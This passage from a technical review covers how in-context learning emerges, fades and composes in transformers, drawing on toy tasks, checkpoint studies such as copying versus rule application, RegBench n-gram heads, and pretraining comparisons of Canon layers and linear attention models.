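$$\mathcal L=\big(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

Here $a$ stands for the first-layer part of in-context learning, $d$ for the first-layer part of the hybrid, and $b$ and $c$ for the shared parts. Stars mark the target values. The constant $\mu$ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run, and $\alpha$ sets the competition for the first layer. In simulations $d$ has eight times as many dimensions as $a$, so it is slower to learn. The outcome is easiest to see with single numbers. If every target is 1, the shared parts are already in place and $\alpha=0.1$, the losses are:

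| Strategy | $a$ | $d$ | Loss with $\mu=0.1$ | Loss with $\mu=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A model that has learned in-context learning can still lower its loss by switching to the hybrid strategy when $\mu=0.1$, but not when $\mu=0$. Whichever strategy forms first should therefore persist when $\mu=0$.

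To test this prediction, the experimenters had to make in-context learning as good as the hybrid. In-context learning is probably weaker because it must match two different drawings of one character, whereas the hybrid matches a drawing with a fixed label. So they put the exact query drawing in the context, and in-context learning persisted. It also persisted in the 12-layer set-up of the 2023 experiments, but that is a weaker test because in-context learning had not fully faded in the comparison run either.

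Repeated tokens in text share one embedding, so they resemble the condition with identical drawings. If the same explanation holds for language models, literal copying should survive longer training, while few-shot tasks that require matching sentences by meaning should be more likely to fade.

### A trade-off between fit and simplicity

In-context learning can also fade in tasks without pictures or labels. In Park, Lubana and colleagues' *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), a two-layer transformer learned to continue sequences from 128 Markov chains. After about 600 steps, its error dropped sharply on both the training chains and new ones, but the error on new chains then rose again.

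Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, set out to predict when this happens. They compare a model with the two kinds of Bayesian predictor from the experiments on task diversity, and call the one limited to the training tasks memorising and the one with the broader prior generalising. Memorising gives a lower training loss but is more complex, since it requires storing every task. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

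$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-C(D),$$

where $\Delta L$ is the advantage in loss, $C$ is the penalty for extra complexity, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Early in training the penalty dominates and the model generalises. The first term grows with training, and the switch comes when the two are equal:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{C(D)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

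If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the switch take four times as long. Halving the loss advantage as well would make it sixteen times as long.

The full formula has three free parameters, one of which shapes the penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor. Across linear regression, classification and a task of guessing the contents of urns, the predicted weight on memorising correlated at 0.98 or more with the measured weight. In the urn task, time to transience grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted, though the last two measurements deviated from the predicted curve. Models drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks, so the task-diversity threshold may partly mark the point where fading becomes too slow to observe.

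Under the formula, in-context learning can also last indefinitely. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors give nearly the same answers, $\Delta L$ approaches zero and $N^*$ grows without limit.

The effect of model size is harder to predict. In these experiments, wider feed-forward layers led to more memorising, but in the character experiments a wider residual stream slowed the loss of in-context learning. Larger language models usually have both wider feed-forward layers and a wider residual stream.

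### Generalising as an unfinished form of memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, reproduce the fading of in-context learning without competing circuits. They study kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and so cannot develop new internal mechanisms. They train it on linear regression tasks whose weight vectors come from a limited pool. As the data increase, it learns simple polynomial terms before complicated ones.

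With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a pool that averages zero, the first useful term has degree three:

$$\hat y\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}} .$$

This is one gradient step from zero, and after allowing for the scale of the inputs, its step size matches the one Ahn and colleagues derived for linear attention. It works for any weight vector, including new ones. The higher-degree terms encode which vectors are in the pool, and learning them raises the error on new tasks. On this account, training moves the model towards the memorising solution from the start, and the model generalises only because it has not yet reached that solution.

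The theory predicts that the statistics of the pool of training tasks matter more than its size. In one test, a network with fixed random features was trained on only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and vary equally in every direction. It generalised almost perfectly and had not memorised the tasks after a billion samples. Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on 256-task pools that differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which measure one way a distribution can depart from a Gaussian. With an ordinary pool, the transformer generalised and later memorised the tasks. Reducing the fourth-order statistics to 30% of their usual size delayed memorisation, and when they were removed, the transformer kept generalising for the whole run.

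That is good causal evidence in a model that can develop circuits, but it does not rule out competition between circuits in the character task. Turnbull and Simon derive their result only for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They leave natural language to later work, and nobody knows what the low-degree part of a corpus would be.

Under all three accounts, in-context learning fades only if memorising eventually gives a lower training loss. For language models, whether pretraining on text meets that condition matters more than which account is right.

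### A rule that fades during pretraining

Small language models can also lose a grammatical rule they learned earlier in training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tested it on prompts such as "Sue cried because". The next pronoun should be "she", but "he" is more common in the corpus. In one run, the model chose "she" on 94% of such prompts by step 925 and on almost none by step 3,500. It stayed at 100% accuracy on prompts such as "Tom cried because", where the rule and the more common pronoun agree. The loss curve did not show the change.

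The rule persisted in all nine runs on TinyStories but in none of the runs on the web corpus. TinyStories is a corpus of simple stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. To test whether this pattern sustained the rule, Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names. The more cases they changed, the weaker the rule became, and it disappeared when they changed every case. Adding supporting sentences to the web corpus did not restore the rule, even at three times the TinyStories rate.

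They also tested public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and of OLMo-1B. The rule appeared early in all of them, then collapsed in the smallest Pythia models but not at 410 million parameters. Two of the four predictions they registered for the public models failed, one of them by 0.008, but the general pattern of rise and collapse is clear.

This shows that a language model can lose an ability during ordinary pretraining even though the data still contains the evidence for it. The lost ability is not in-context learning, because the model has to know from its weights that Sue is usually a girl's name. In the toy tasks, a large store of memorised answers replaces a simple general strategy, whereas here a cruder habit of writing "he" replaces a specific rule.

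### What a language model would have to show

None of these studies shows in-context learning itself fading in large-scale pretraining. The 2023 paper notes that nobody had yet documented such fading in large language models, and suggests that the long tail of word frequencies may delay it. Its practical concern is overtraining, in which developers train a small model on far more data than is optimal for their computing budget, because small models are cheaper to run.

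Convincing evidence that in-context learning fades would need a series of checkpoints in which few-shot accuracy peaks and then falls while the training loss continues to improve. The prompts should use new or arbitrary labels, so that the model cannot answer from stored knowledge. The gain from adding examples is a poor measure, because it also shrinks when the model gets better at the task without them. The difference in loss between early and late tokens has the same weakness, because it shrinks if predictions early in a text improve faster than later ones.

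Token-loss difference and the strength of function-vector heads show no general decline across the checkpoints that Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt followed. But the strength of these heads does not measure how well a model uses its prompt, and Pythia's training run of 300 billion tokens is short compared with those of heavily overtrained models.

### Text that no model can memorise in advance

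There is good reason to expect in-context learning to last in language models. A news report may introduce an unknown company in its first sentence and mention it ten more times. The model could not have learned that name earlier in training, so it must use the context to predict the later mentions. The same is true of new facts, code and table layouts. In the character task, by contrast, the model sees the same 1,600 characters throughout training.

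*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* gives this argument a mathematical form for small attention-only transformers. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries that are rare tokens, which never recur in training, and $f_v$ the share of common queries whose usual association is wrong in the current context. Once the model has memorised the usual associations, the training signal for in-context learning shrinks to a fraction

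$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former strength. If 20% of queries are rare and 10% of the common ones break the usual association, 28% of the signal remains. It never reaches zero while new tokens keep arriving. The theorem concerns how in-context learning emerges after memorising, the reverse of the order in the character experiments, so applying it to persistence is an extrapolation. The argument also weakens if developers train on the same text many times, because its names then stop being new.

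In-context learning could still fade for particular words. The link between France and Paris is common enough for a model to memorise thoroughly, and long training might strengthen it until it overrides a prompt that pairs France with Berlin. The model could keep using its copying heads for unfamiliar names, so a test with made-up words would miss the change. Experiments with flipped pairs could detect it if they compared common and rare words at successive checkpoints. Results from finished models do not show whether this fading occurs. Larger Qwen3 models follow contradictory labels more readily, but that is an effect of size, and training longer at a fixed size could have the opposite effect.

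## From copying to applying rules across language model checkpoints

Accuracy at successive checkpoints can show that a language model has begun to get a prompt right, but not which part of the prompt it used. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a prompt on which copying an example and applying a rule give different answers, and tested released models and their checkpoints on it. In this shortened version, each word takes one ending for size and another for number:

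```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

Big words take "-or" and plural words take "-nak", so the right answer is *wug-or-nak*. No example is both big and plural. The closest example is "big one", and copying its endings gives *wug-or-um*. The full prompts have 14 examples in random order, with new words and endings every time, so a model cannot have learned the answer in training.

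If $p_r$ is the probability of the answer that follows the rules and $p_c$ that of the copied one, the two main scores are

$$m=\log p_r-\log p_c,\qquad P(\text{copy})=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_r}.$$

A model that assigns a probability of 2% to *wug-or-nak* and 6% to *wug-or-um* has a copy probability of 0.75 and an $m$ of −1.1 nats. Both measures ignore the other 92% of the probability, so Yang and colleagues also record how often the right answer ranks first among the four possible combinations of endings, and how often the model writes it without being given candidates.

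To find out which part of the prompt controls the choice, they stop the answer position from attending to certain tokens and measure the change in $m$. They block either the closest ending (the "-um" in the "big one" example) or the requested value (the "many" in the question). The measure of control is the average difference between the sizes of the two changes:

$$D=\operatorname{mean}\big(|\Delta m_{\text{closest ending}}|-|\Delta m_{\text{requested value}}|\big).$$

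| Model | $m$, full prompt | $m$, closest ending blocked | $m$, requested value blocked | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −2.1 | +2.6 | −4.3 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +8.9 | +9.8 | −1.5 | −9.5 |

$D$ is positive when the closest ending matters more and negative when the requested value does. But $D$ also depends on the model's preference, $m$. In both rows, blocking the closest ending raises $m$ to $m_e$ and blocking the requested value lowers it to $m_q$, so $D=m_e+m_q-2m$. $D$ therefore tends to become negative simply because a model comes to favour the right answer. It is more informative to look at when $D$ changes sign, because this can happen before the preference changes sign.

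### Seventeen finished models

Six of 17 finished models have a copy probability of at least 0.70, eight are at or below 0.30, and three lie between. Here are six of them:

| Model | Copy probability | Right answer ranks first | Writes right answer | Writes only one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 75% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 83% |
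| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 4% |

Size does not explain which models copy, since Pythia-12B does and Qwen3-1.7B does not. Size does matter within the newer families, as in Qwen2.5, where the copy probability falls from 0.86 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.02 at 7 billion. Five of the six copying models are Pythia models, whose training ended at 300 billion tokens, which may have been too early. Short training cannot be the whole explanation, because OLMoE still favours the copied answer after 5 trillion tokens.

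The last column gives some reason for caution about the writing test. When OLMo-2-7B fails, it usually writes one ending and stops, as eight of the 14 example lines do. It copies the closest example on only 4% of prompts.

The copying models' answers do depend on the question. Yang and colleagues replaced a model's activation at the requested value with one from a prompt requesting the other value. The Pythia models then wrote the newly requested combination 59–69% of the time if the examples already included it, but at most 8% of the time if they did not. The composing models wrote it 26–91% of the time when it was missing from the examples. Weakening the copying helps Pythia-2.8B choose an ending much more than it helps it build the whole word. Replacing the outputs of its strongest induction heads, which copy from earlier in the context, raised its accuracy on the next ending from 18%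 to 49%, but its accuracy on the whole word only from 5% to 11%.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* reports a similar gap between having a mechanism and using it well, but across different numbers of examples in the prompt instead of training time. A circuit for abstract rules already worked when accuracy was low. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

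### The order of events in OLMo-2-7B

Yang and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B most closely. Apart from the interval for $D$, the dates come from curves fitted to the checkpoints:

| Event | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word in over 85% of answers | 11 |
| Gives the right ending for the first feature, such as size, 70% of the time | 76 |
| Writes combinations shown in the prompt 50% of the time | 224 |
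| Gives the right ending for the second feature, such as number, 70% of the time | 338 |
| $D$ turns negative | 336–630 |
| Ranks the unshown combination first on over 25% of prompts (chance) | 1,464 |
| Writes the unshown combination on 15% of prompts | 3,586 |

On 320 new prompts, $D$ changed sign in the same interval, and accuracy crossed chance at about 1,790 billion tokens. The requested value thus outweighs the closest ending long before the model reliably ranks the right answer first. When Yang and colleagues accounted for $m$, the change in $D$ came even earlier, between 168 and 336 billion tokens. The link between $D$ and preference therefore does not explain the early change.

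The gap before accuracy rises is harder to interpret. Accuracy was near 25% at 5 billion tokens, when the model had not learned any of this, and below 25% at 630 billion because the model favoured wrong answers. Accuracy therefore had to return to chance before it could exceed it. By 630 billion tokens, the right answer was also about as probable as the copied one, so the change in control and the change in preference fall in the same interval.

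In the example, the two remaining candidates are *wug-il-um* and *wug-il-nak*, and one of them must often have ranked first. A model that copied the "small many" example would write *wug-il-nak*. Sensitivity to "many" may therefore begin partly as a change in which example the model copies. A negative $D$ does not rule this out, but the four-choice test does when the right answer ranks first.

Models often learn the parts of a combined task before the whole, but not always. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the checkpoints of four model families. Some tasks combined two others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models learned the combined task no earlier than either part in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in three. Models learned the tasks in a similar order when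 every task had the same accuracy threshold (average rank correlation 0.81), but the agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's best score. The dates for OLMo-2-7B also depend on thresholds, which range from 85% for repeating a word to 15% for writing the unshown combination.

### Sixteen other training runs

Yang and colleagues also tested checkpoints from 16 other training runs. Six of these end above chance and ten below. The dates here are the first tested checkpoints to pass each mark, so they differ slightly from the fitted ones:

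| Run | $D$ negative | Right answer favoured over copied | Accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 630 billion | 630 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| OLMo-3-7B | 600 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Comma-v0.1-1T | 545 billion | 818 billion | 818 billion |
| OLMo-2-13B | 336 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2.5 trillion |
| SmolLM3-3B | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 838 billion | 838 billion | 2.0 trillion |
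| Marin-8B | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion | by 2.7 trillion |

Only OLMo-3-7B and Comma match OLMo-2-7B on all six of the study's checks. In OLMo-2-13B, $D$ turned negative early, was positive again at 630 billion tokens, and later turned negative again. In SmolLM3, the influence of the closest ending later rose back above 80% of its peak. OLMo-7B-0424 is a real exception, because its $D$ stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had crossed chance. Marin had passed every mark by its first public checkpoint, so its checkpoints don't show the order in which it passed them.

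None of the ten runs that ended below chance kept a negative $D$. We would expect this if composing requires control by the requested value, but the arithmetic link between $D$ and preference would produce much the same pattern.

The evidence for the order comes from few independent sources. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained four of the seven successful models, and the only support from other developers comes from Comma and SmolLM3, which showed the later reversal. Yang and colleagues also selected several runs because their final models did well, so seven out of 17 can't be used to estimate how often pretraining leads to composition.

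### Training directly on the task

For toy studies, the most important result comes from fine-tuning Pythia-1.4B on prompts of this kind. Yang and colleagues had predicted that $D$ would turn negative at least 250 steps before accuracy clearly exceeded chance. Instead, in both runs, $D$ turned negative at step 20 (640 prompts, at 32 per step), while accuracy exceeded chance by step 10 or 20 and passed 90% by step 50. The closest ending kept its influence, while the effect of the requested value grew from 2 to more than 20 nats.

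A toy transformer trained only on this task might therefore never go through the long stage where the requested value has control but accuracy is low. *Beyond Induction Heads* studies how transformers learn to infer a task from context when they cannot copy the answer, and describes several phases of circuit formation. These phases may be real but still not predict the order or spacing of events in a language model's pretraining.

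Yang and colleagues conclude that the order is a property of pretraining and not of the task. Fine-tuning shows that the task can be learned without this order, but pretraining does not always produce it. In another version of the test, which replaced the made-up words and endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B crossed chance at about 143 billion tokens, and the requested value first outweighed the closest example at 168 billion. The difference between these two points is within the margin of error. The model also reached the 15% mark for writing unshown combinations (131 billion) long before the 50% mark for shown ones (815 billion). It thus learned two versions of the task in different orders during the same training run, so the order seems to depend on both the pretraining and the form of the prompt.

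### Which training text produces the change

To find out what causes the shift, Yang and colleagues took partly trained SmolLM2 models and continued training them on different kinds of text or with different objectives.

| Further training | Model size | Writes the unshown combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 1.7 billion | 1% |
| Natural passages that define a term and later use it | 1.7 billion | 1% |
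| 3% synthetic documents that define endings and query them | 1.7 billion | 99% |
| Original documents, with a penalty on ten copying heads | 360 million | 0% |

With the synthetic documents, the larger model wrote the right word 56% of the time after only 50 million tokens of training, about 1.5 million of them synthetic. Its predictions of ordinary text did not get measurably worse. The natural passages had no effect across a billion tokens, even when a dictionary-style definition preceded them.

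With the penalty, the copying heads almost stopped attending to the closest ending. But the copy probability was still about 0.56 at the end, $D$ stayed positive, and the model never wrote the missing word. Suppressing copying therefore did not by itself teach this model to apply the rules, although Şahin and colleagues found that few-shot learning can develop with little reward for copying.

The smaller model also did not need practice with missing combinations. In one set of synthetic documents, every queried combination had already appeared with another word, so the model could answer by copying from the right example. Models trained on this set wrote unshown combinations on 65% and 77% of prompts in two runs, compared with 71% and 84% for models that had practised them. Repeatedly choosing the right example to copy from was apparently nearly as effective as practice at applying the rule.

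The new skill did not transfer far. In the smaller model, it carried over to two versions of the task with the same structure, one with codes and one with real noun endings from Southern Quechua. In the larger model, scores on five other composition tasks each changed by no more than three percentage points, but the model was too weak at these tasks for a fair test. Yang and colleagues therefore trained small add-on weights for five models with 7–8 billion parameters. All five then wrote the missing word on at least 91% of prompts, but none met the study's standard for transfer. OLMo-2-7B got 17–22 percentage points worse at SCAN, a task in which models translate commands into sequences of actions.

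Exercises made from real documents had nearly the opposite effect. A language model rewrote passages into short problems that depend on a local definition, for example by renaming California "Wisconsin" and then asking for California's new name. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on 57 million tokens of these exercises and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original documents. With made-up labels, the model trained on exercises was 17.6 points more accurate on TREC (types of question), 17.2 on DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) and 3.7 on Yahoo (question topics). It also improved when the prompt swapped the meanings of real labels. But it still copied on the made-up-word test, and it scored a few points lower on some tasks that involve following relations described in the prompt.

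Yang and colleagues infer that models learn to use the prompt in the particular way that helps them predict their training text. The results fit this, but the synthetic documents, unlike the natural passages, have both queries and the test's layout of features, words and endings. Training on documents with that layout but no queries would show how much of the gain comes from practice at answering and how much from familiarity with the format.

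## Controlled training corpora and their predictions at billion-parameter scale

The synthetic documents that taught SmolLM2 to combine endings were a small addition to natural text. An intermediate testbed uses a wholly artificial corpus that resembles language more than a list of regression examples does. The corpus has a vocabulary of tokens and documents with hidden rules that the model must infer, and the model is trained to predict the next token. Because the experimenter writes the program that generates the documents, they know the correct next-token probabilities and can keep the test rules out of training.

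The hidden-Markov corpus GINC was an early testbed of this kind, but it had only five rules, and in-context learning failed on new ones. Two later projects each found an architectural change that helped in a testbed and then tried it on models trained on natural text.

### A new language in every document

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, built a corpus called RegBench. Each document contains 10 to 20 strings from one artificial language, and the test languages do not occur in training. To make a language, the program draws a random finite automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with a symbol. A string is a random walk along the arrows, and all arrows out of a state are equally likely. RegBench automata have 4 to 12 states. Here is a smaller, made-up one:

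| State | Possible symbols and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 1 (start) | a → 2, b → 3 |
| 2 | c → 1 |
| 3 | a → 1 |

It could produce this document:

```
acbaac | babaac | acacba
```

The model receives the symbols but not the states. The last string ends in state 1, so the next symbol is *a* or *b*, each with a probability of one half. An induction head would match the eight earlier occurrences of *a*. Five of them are followed by *c*, so the head would favour *c*, which is impossible here. Matching the last two symbols, *ba*, works better, because *ba* occurs three times earlier and is followed by *a* twice and *b* once.

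Akyürek and colleagues measure such errors by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 when the two distributions do not overlap. In the example, matching one symbol gives an error of 0.63 and matching two gives 0.17.

RegBench separates architectures more clearly than a simpler recall task does. On the recall task, nine of ten architectures could identify which item had followed another when given 5,000 training examples. On RegBench, transformers did much better than the other architectures, most of which did worse than simple counting methods unless they had a lot of training data.

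In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, Akyürek and colleagues found a longer version of the induction circuit. Two early heads attend to the previous token, so each position comes to hold a record of the two tokens before it. A head in the fifth layer then attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. They call this an n-gram head. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, an idealised head that matches $n$ tokens has the attention weights

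$$a_n(i,j)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t_{j-1-k}=t_{i-k}\ \text{ for } k=0,\dots,n-1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad j\le i .$$

With $n=1$ this is an ordinary induction head.

The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were also closer to those from counting n-grams than to those from inferring the automaton. Their average distance was 0.16 from a small network that saw only n-gram frequencies, 0.21 from a simple three-gram model, and 0.31 from an algorithm that tries to infer the automaton. This evidence is good but indirect, because it consists of attention patterns, information read out of hidden states, and similarity between predictions, and includes no ablations of the heads.

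### Building the heads into language models

Akyürek and colleagues then built fixed n-gram heads into several architectures. They trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a web-based corpus, and replaced two layers with n-gram heads of matching size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. RetNet and gated linear attention (GLA) are related to the linear attention used in the gradient-descent constructions.

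| Architecture | RegBench distance | The same, with n-gram heads | Perplexity on text | The same, with n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.203 | Not reported | 16.96 | 15.82 |
| RetNet | 0.392 | 0.217 | 16.55 | 15.86 |
| GLA | 0.624 | 0.207 | 15.65 | 15.24 |

The heads improved all three models on natural text, lowering the transformer's perplexity by 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats per token. The full set lowered GLA's perplexity by 2.6%, while heads that matched only one token lowered it by 0.7%, so longer matches also helped.

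Of the three unmodified architectures, the transformer did best on RegBench and GLA did worst, but on text their positions were reversed. Perplexity also depends on how well a model predicts facts and grammar, so this does not prove that GLA learns better from context. Still, anyone who used RegBench to choose an architecture for these small language models would have picked the transformer, which had the worst perplexity of the three.

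The transformer also gained most, which is odd because it had developed n-gram heads by itself on RegBench. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that models of this size are not good at learning such heads from text. If so, the experiment shows that the mechanism is useful for text but gives no reason to think that pretraining produces it. They did not test few-shot accuracy either. It may have improved less than perplexity did, because the n-gram heads copy literally and few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

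### Grown and looped models

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* allows a more direct comparison of rankings because it tests three ways of building a transformer on both RegBench and natural text. A dense model has separate weights in every layer from the start. A grown model begins with a few layers and repeatedly duplicates a block of them, and the copies then train separately. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once in each forward pass.

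On RegBench, the grown and looped models both predicted new languages better than the dense one, on average over four training runs. The language models trained on 100 billion tokens, and the dense one had 3 billion parameters:

| Test on natural language | Dense | Grown | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K), eight examples | Lowest | About 7 points above dense | Slightly above dense |
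| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks, five examples | 61.3% | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions), five examples | 39.2% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| Average loss on text | Between the other two | Lowest | Highest |

RegBench therefore predicted the grown model's advantage, but only part of the looped model's results. The mismatch may have little to do with in-context learning, because multiple-choice benchmarks depend heavily on stored knowledge, and the looped language model had about 2.45 billion parameters to store it in. The two looped models also differed considerably in design. The one on RegBench ran two layers six times and was twice as wide as the models it was compared with, whereas the language model ran eight of its 28 layers twice. Each language model was trained only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

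An experiment with handwritten characters gave similar results to RegBench. When a model could either copy a label or memorise it, the grown and looped models kept more of their in-context accuracy over 40 million steps than a 12-layer dense model did. But the grown model did about as well as the four-layer model it had grown from, so its advantage may come from starting shallow.

In the 3-billion-parameter models, the best-known measures of in-context learning moved in opposite directions during training. Few-shot accuracy rose, while token-loss difference fell because predictions early in a text improved faster than predictions late in the text.

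The study also suggests how growing a model might help. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads in the grown language model descend from two heads in the original four-layer network. The study did not trace heads in the RegBench models, so the better scores in the two settings may have different causes.

### A playground of five skills

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, proposes choosing architectures with what he calls a synthetic playground. It consists of five artificial corpora, each of which isolates one skill:

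| Corpus | Task |
|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links listed in the context |
| Brevo | List everything that a given item depends on, in a valid order |
| Capo | Memorise facts from invented biographies |
| Mano | Evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 |
| Lano | Generate strings from a grammar with nested structure |

Depo and Brevo come closest to in-context learning, because the links are new in every sequence. For example, if the context lists K → R, B → M, R → B and M → K, and the question asks for the item two steps after K, the model has to answer B without writing down intermediate steps. All architectures train on the same data for the same number of steps, so the results compare how quickly they learn a skill, not whether they could ever learn it.

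The playground led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, named after the musical form in which voices repeat a melody after a delay. A Canon layer adds to each position a weighted sum of its own vector and those of the three positions before it:

$$h'_t=h_t+\sum_{k=0}^{3}w_k\odot h_{t-k}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each coordinate has its own learned weight. Canon layers can go before or inside the attention step, and before or inside the feed-forward network.

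A Canon layer might help because it copies each token to the next position with a handful of weights, whereas the induction circuit in a transformer normally uses a whole attention head for this. A similar change to the attention keys had already helped the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues. In Allen-Zhu's test of copying 500 tokens, a one-layer transformer needed vectors with at least 128 dimensions, but 16 were enough with a Canon layer.

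In the playground, transformers with Canon layers could follow chains two to four times as long as those without them. On Brevo graphs of up to 110 items, the largest transformer's accuracy rose from 53% to 65%. Several recurrent architectures already used a short convolution of this kind, and Allen-Zhu extended its use throughout the layer and to any architecture.

### Sixty-four pretraining runs

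Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested the playground's predictions by pretraining 64 models from scratch. They had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered and partly rewritten web corpus, or on 2 trillion in some of the smallest models. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. Sixteen runs compared ordinary transformers with transformers that had Canon layers:

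| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

The last column shows how much earlier the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score. Allen-Zhu rounds the figure at 8 billion parameters to 30%. It ranges from about 25% to 34% with different ways of smoothing the curve and small changes to the target score. At 1.3 billion parameters, it ranges from 21% to 46%.

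The gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points on the benchmark average is small but looks real. Allen-Zhu trained each model at two learning rates, and in all four settings the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run. Allen-Zhu did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. The Canon models also used a reduced form of rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens in attention, so the gain can't be attributed to Canon alone.

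Part 4.1 had made the same comparison with 1.3 billion parameters and only 100 billion tokens, a typical budget for academic research. Differences between random seeds were larger than the gain from Canon layers. The later success could have come from the additional tokens or from the better corpus, and Allen-Zhu says he cannot tell which.

### Linear models and the delta rule

The other 48 runs concern models whose memory does not grow with the length of the text. If linear attention has no softmax, it can store the sum over all earlier tokens in one matrix $S_t$ and update it at each step. GLA lets the old content decay and adds the new value $v_t$ under its key $k_t$. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) first looks up what the memory already returns for that key, and then stores only the correction:

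$$\text{GLA:}\quad S_t=S_{t-1}\operatorname{Diag}(\alpha_t)+v_tk_t^\top$$

$$\text{GDN:}\quad S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-\alpha_tS_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

GDN's correction, known as the delta rule, is exactly one gradient step of size $\beta_t$ on the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert v_t-Sk_t\rVert^2$, starting from the decayed memory. GDN is therefore a language model with something like the regression construction built in, so one might expect it to have an advantage.

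Allen-Zhu compared improved versions of both, GLA5 and GDN2, with the same parameter count and memory size. All the linear models had one short convolution, with or without Canon layers. Without Canon layers, GDN2's benchmark average was 0.4 to 1.1 points higher than GLA5's at every size. With them, the averages were within 0.3 points and the training losses were nearly the same. Allen-Zhu infers that the delta rule mostly helps by making nearby tokens easier to retrieve.

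That inference may be too strong, because GDN2 with Canon layers still led on MMLU by 1.3 points at 3 billion parameters and by 1.0 at 8 billion. The benchmarks also rely mainly on stored knowledge, while a rule for correcting memories should matter more when the context supplies new facts. Still, the result suggests that a built-in gradient step contributes little to predicting ordinary text once a model has enough local mixing.

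### Retrieval from a short context

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 had higher benchmark averages than any transformer of the same size. Yet they were much worse at using facts from the prompt. Allen-Zhu wrote prompts that state five people's birth years, mixed in unrelated text from Wikipedia and asked for one of the years. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
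|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99% | At least 99% |
| 500 tokens | At least 99.5% | 94.9–98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

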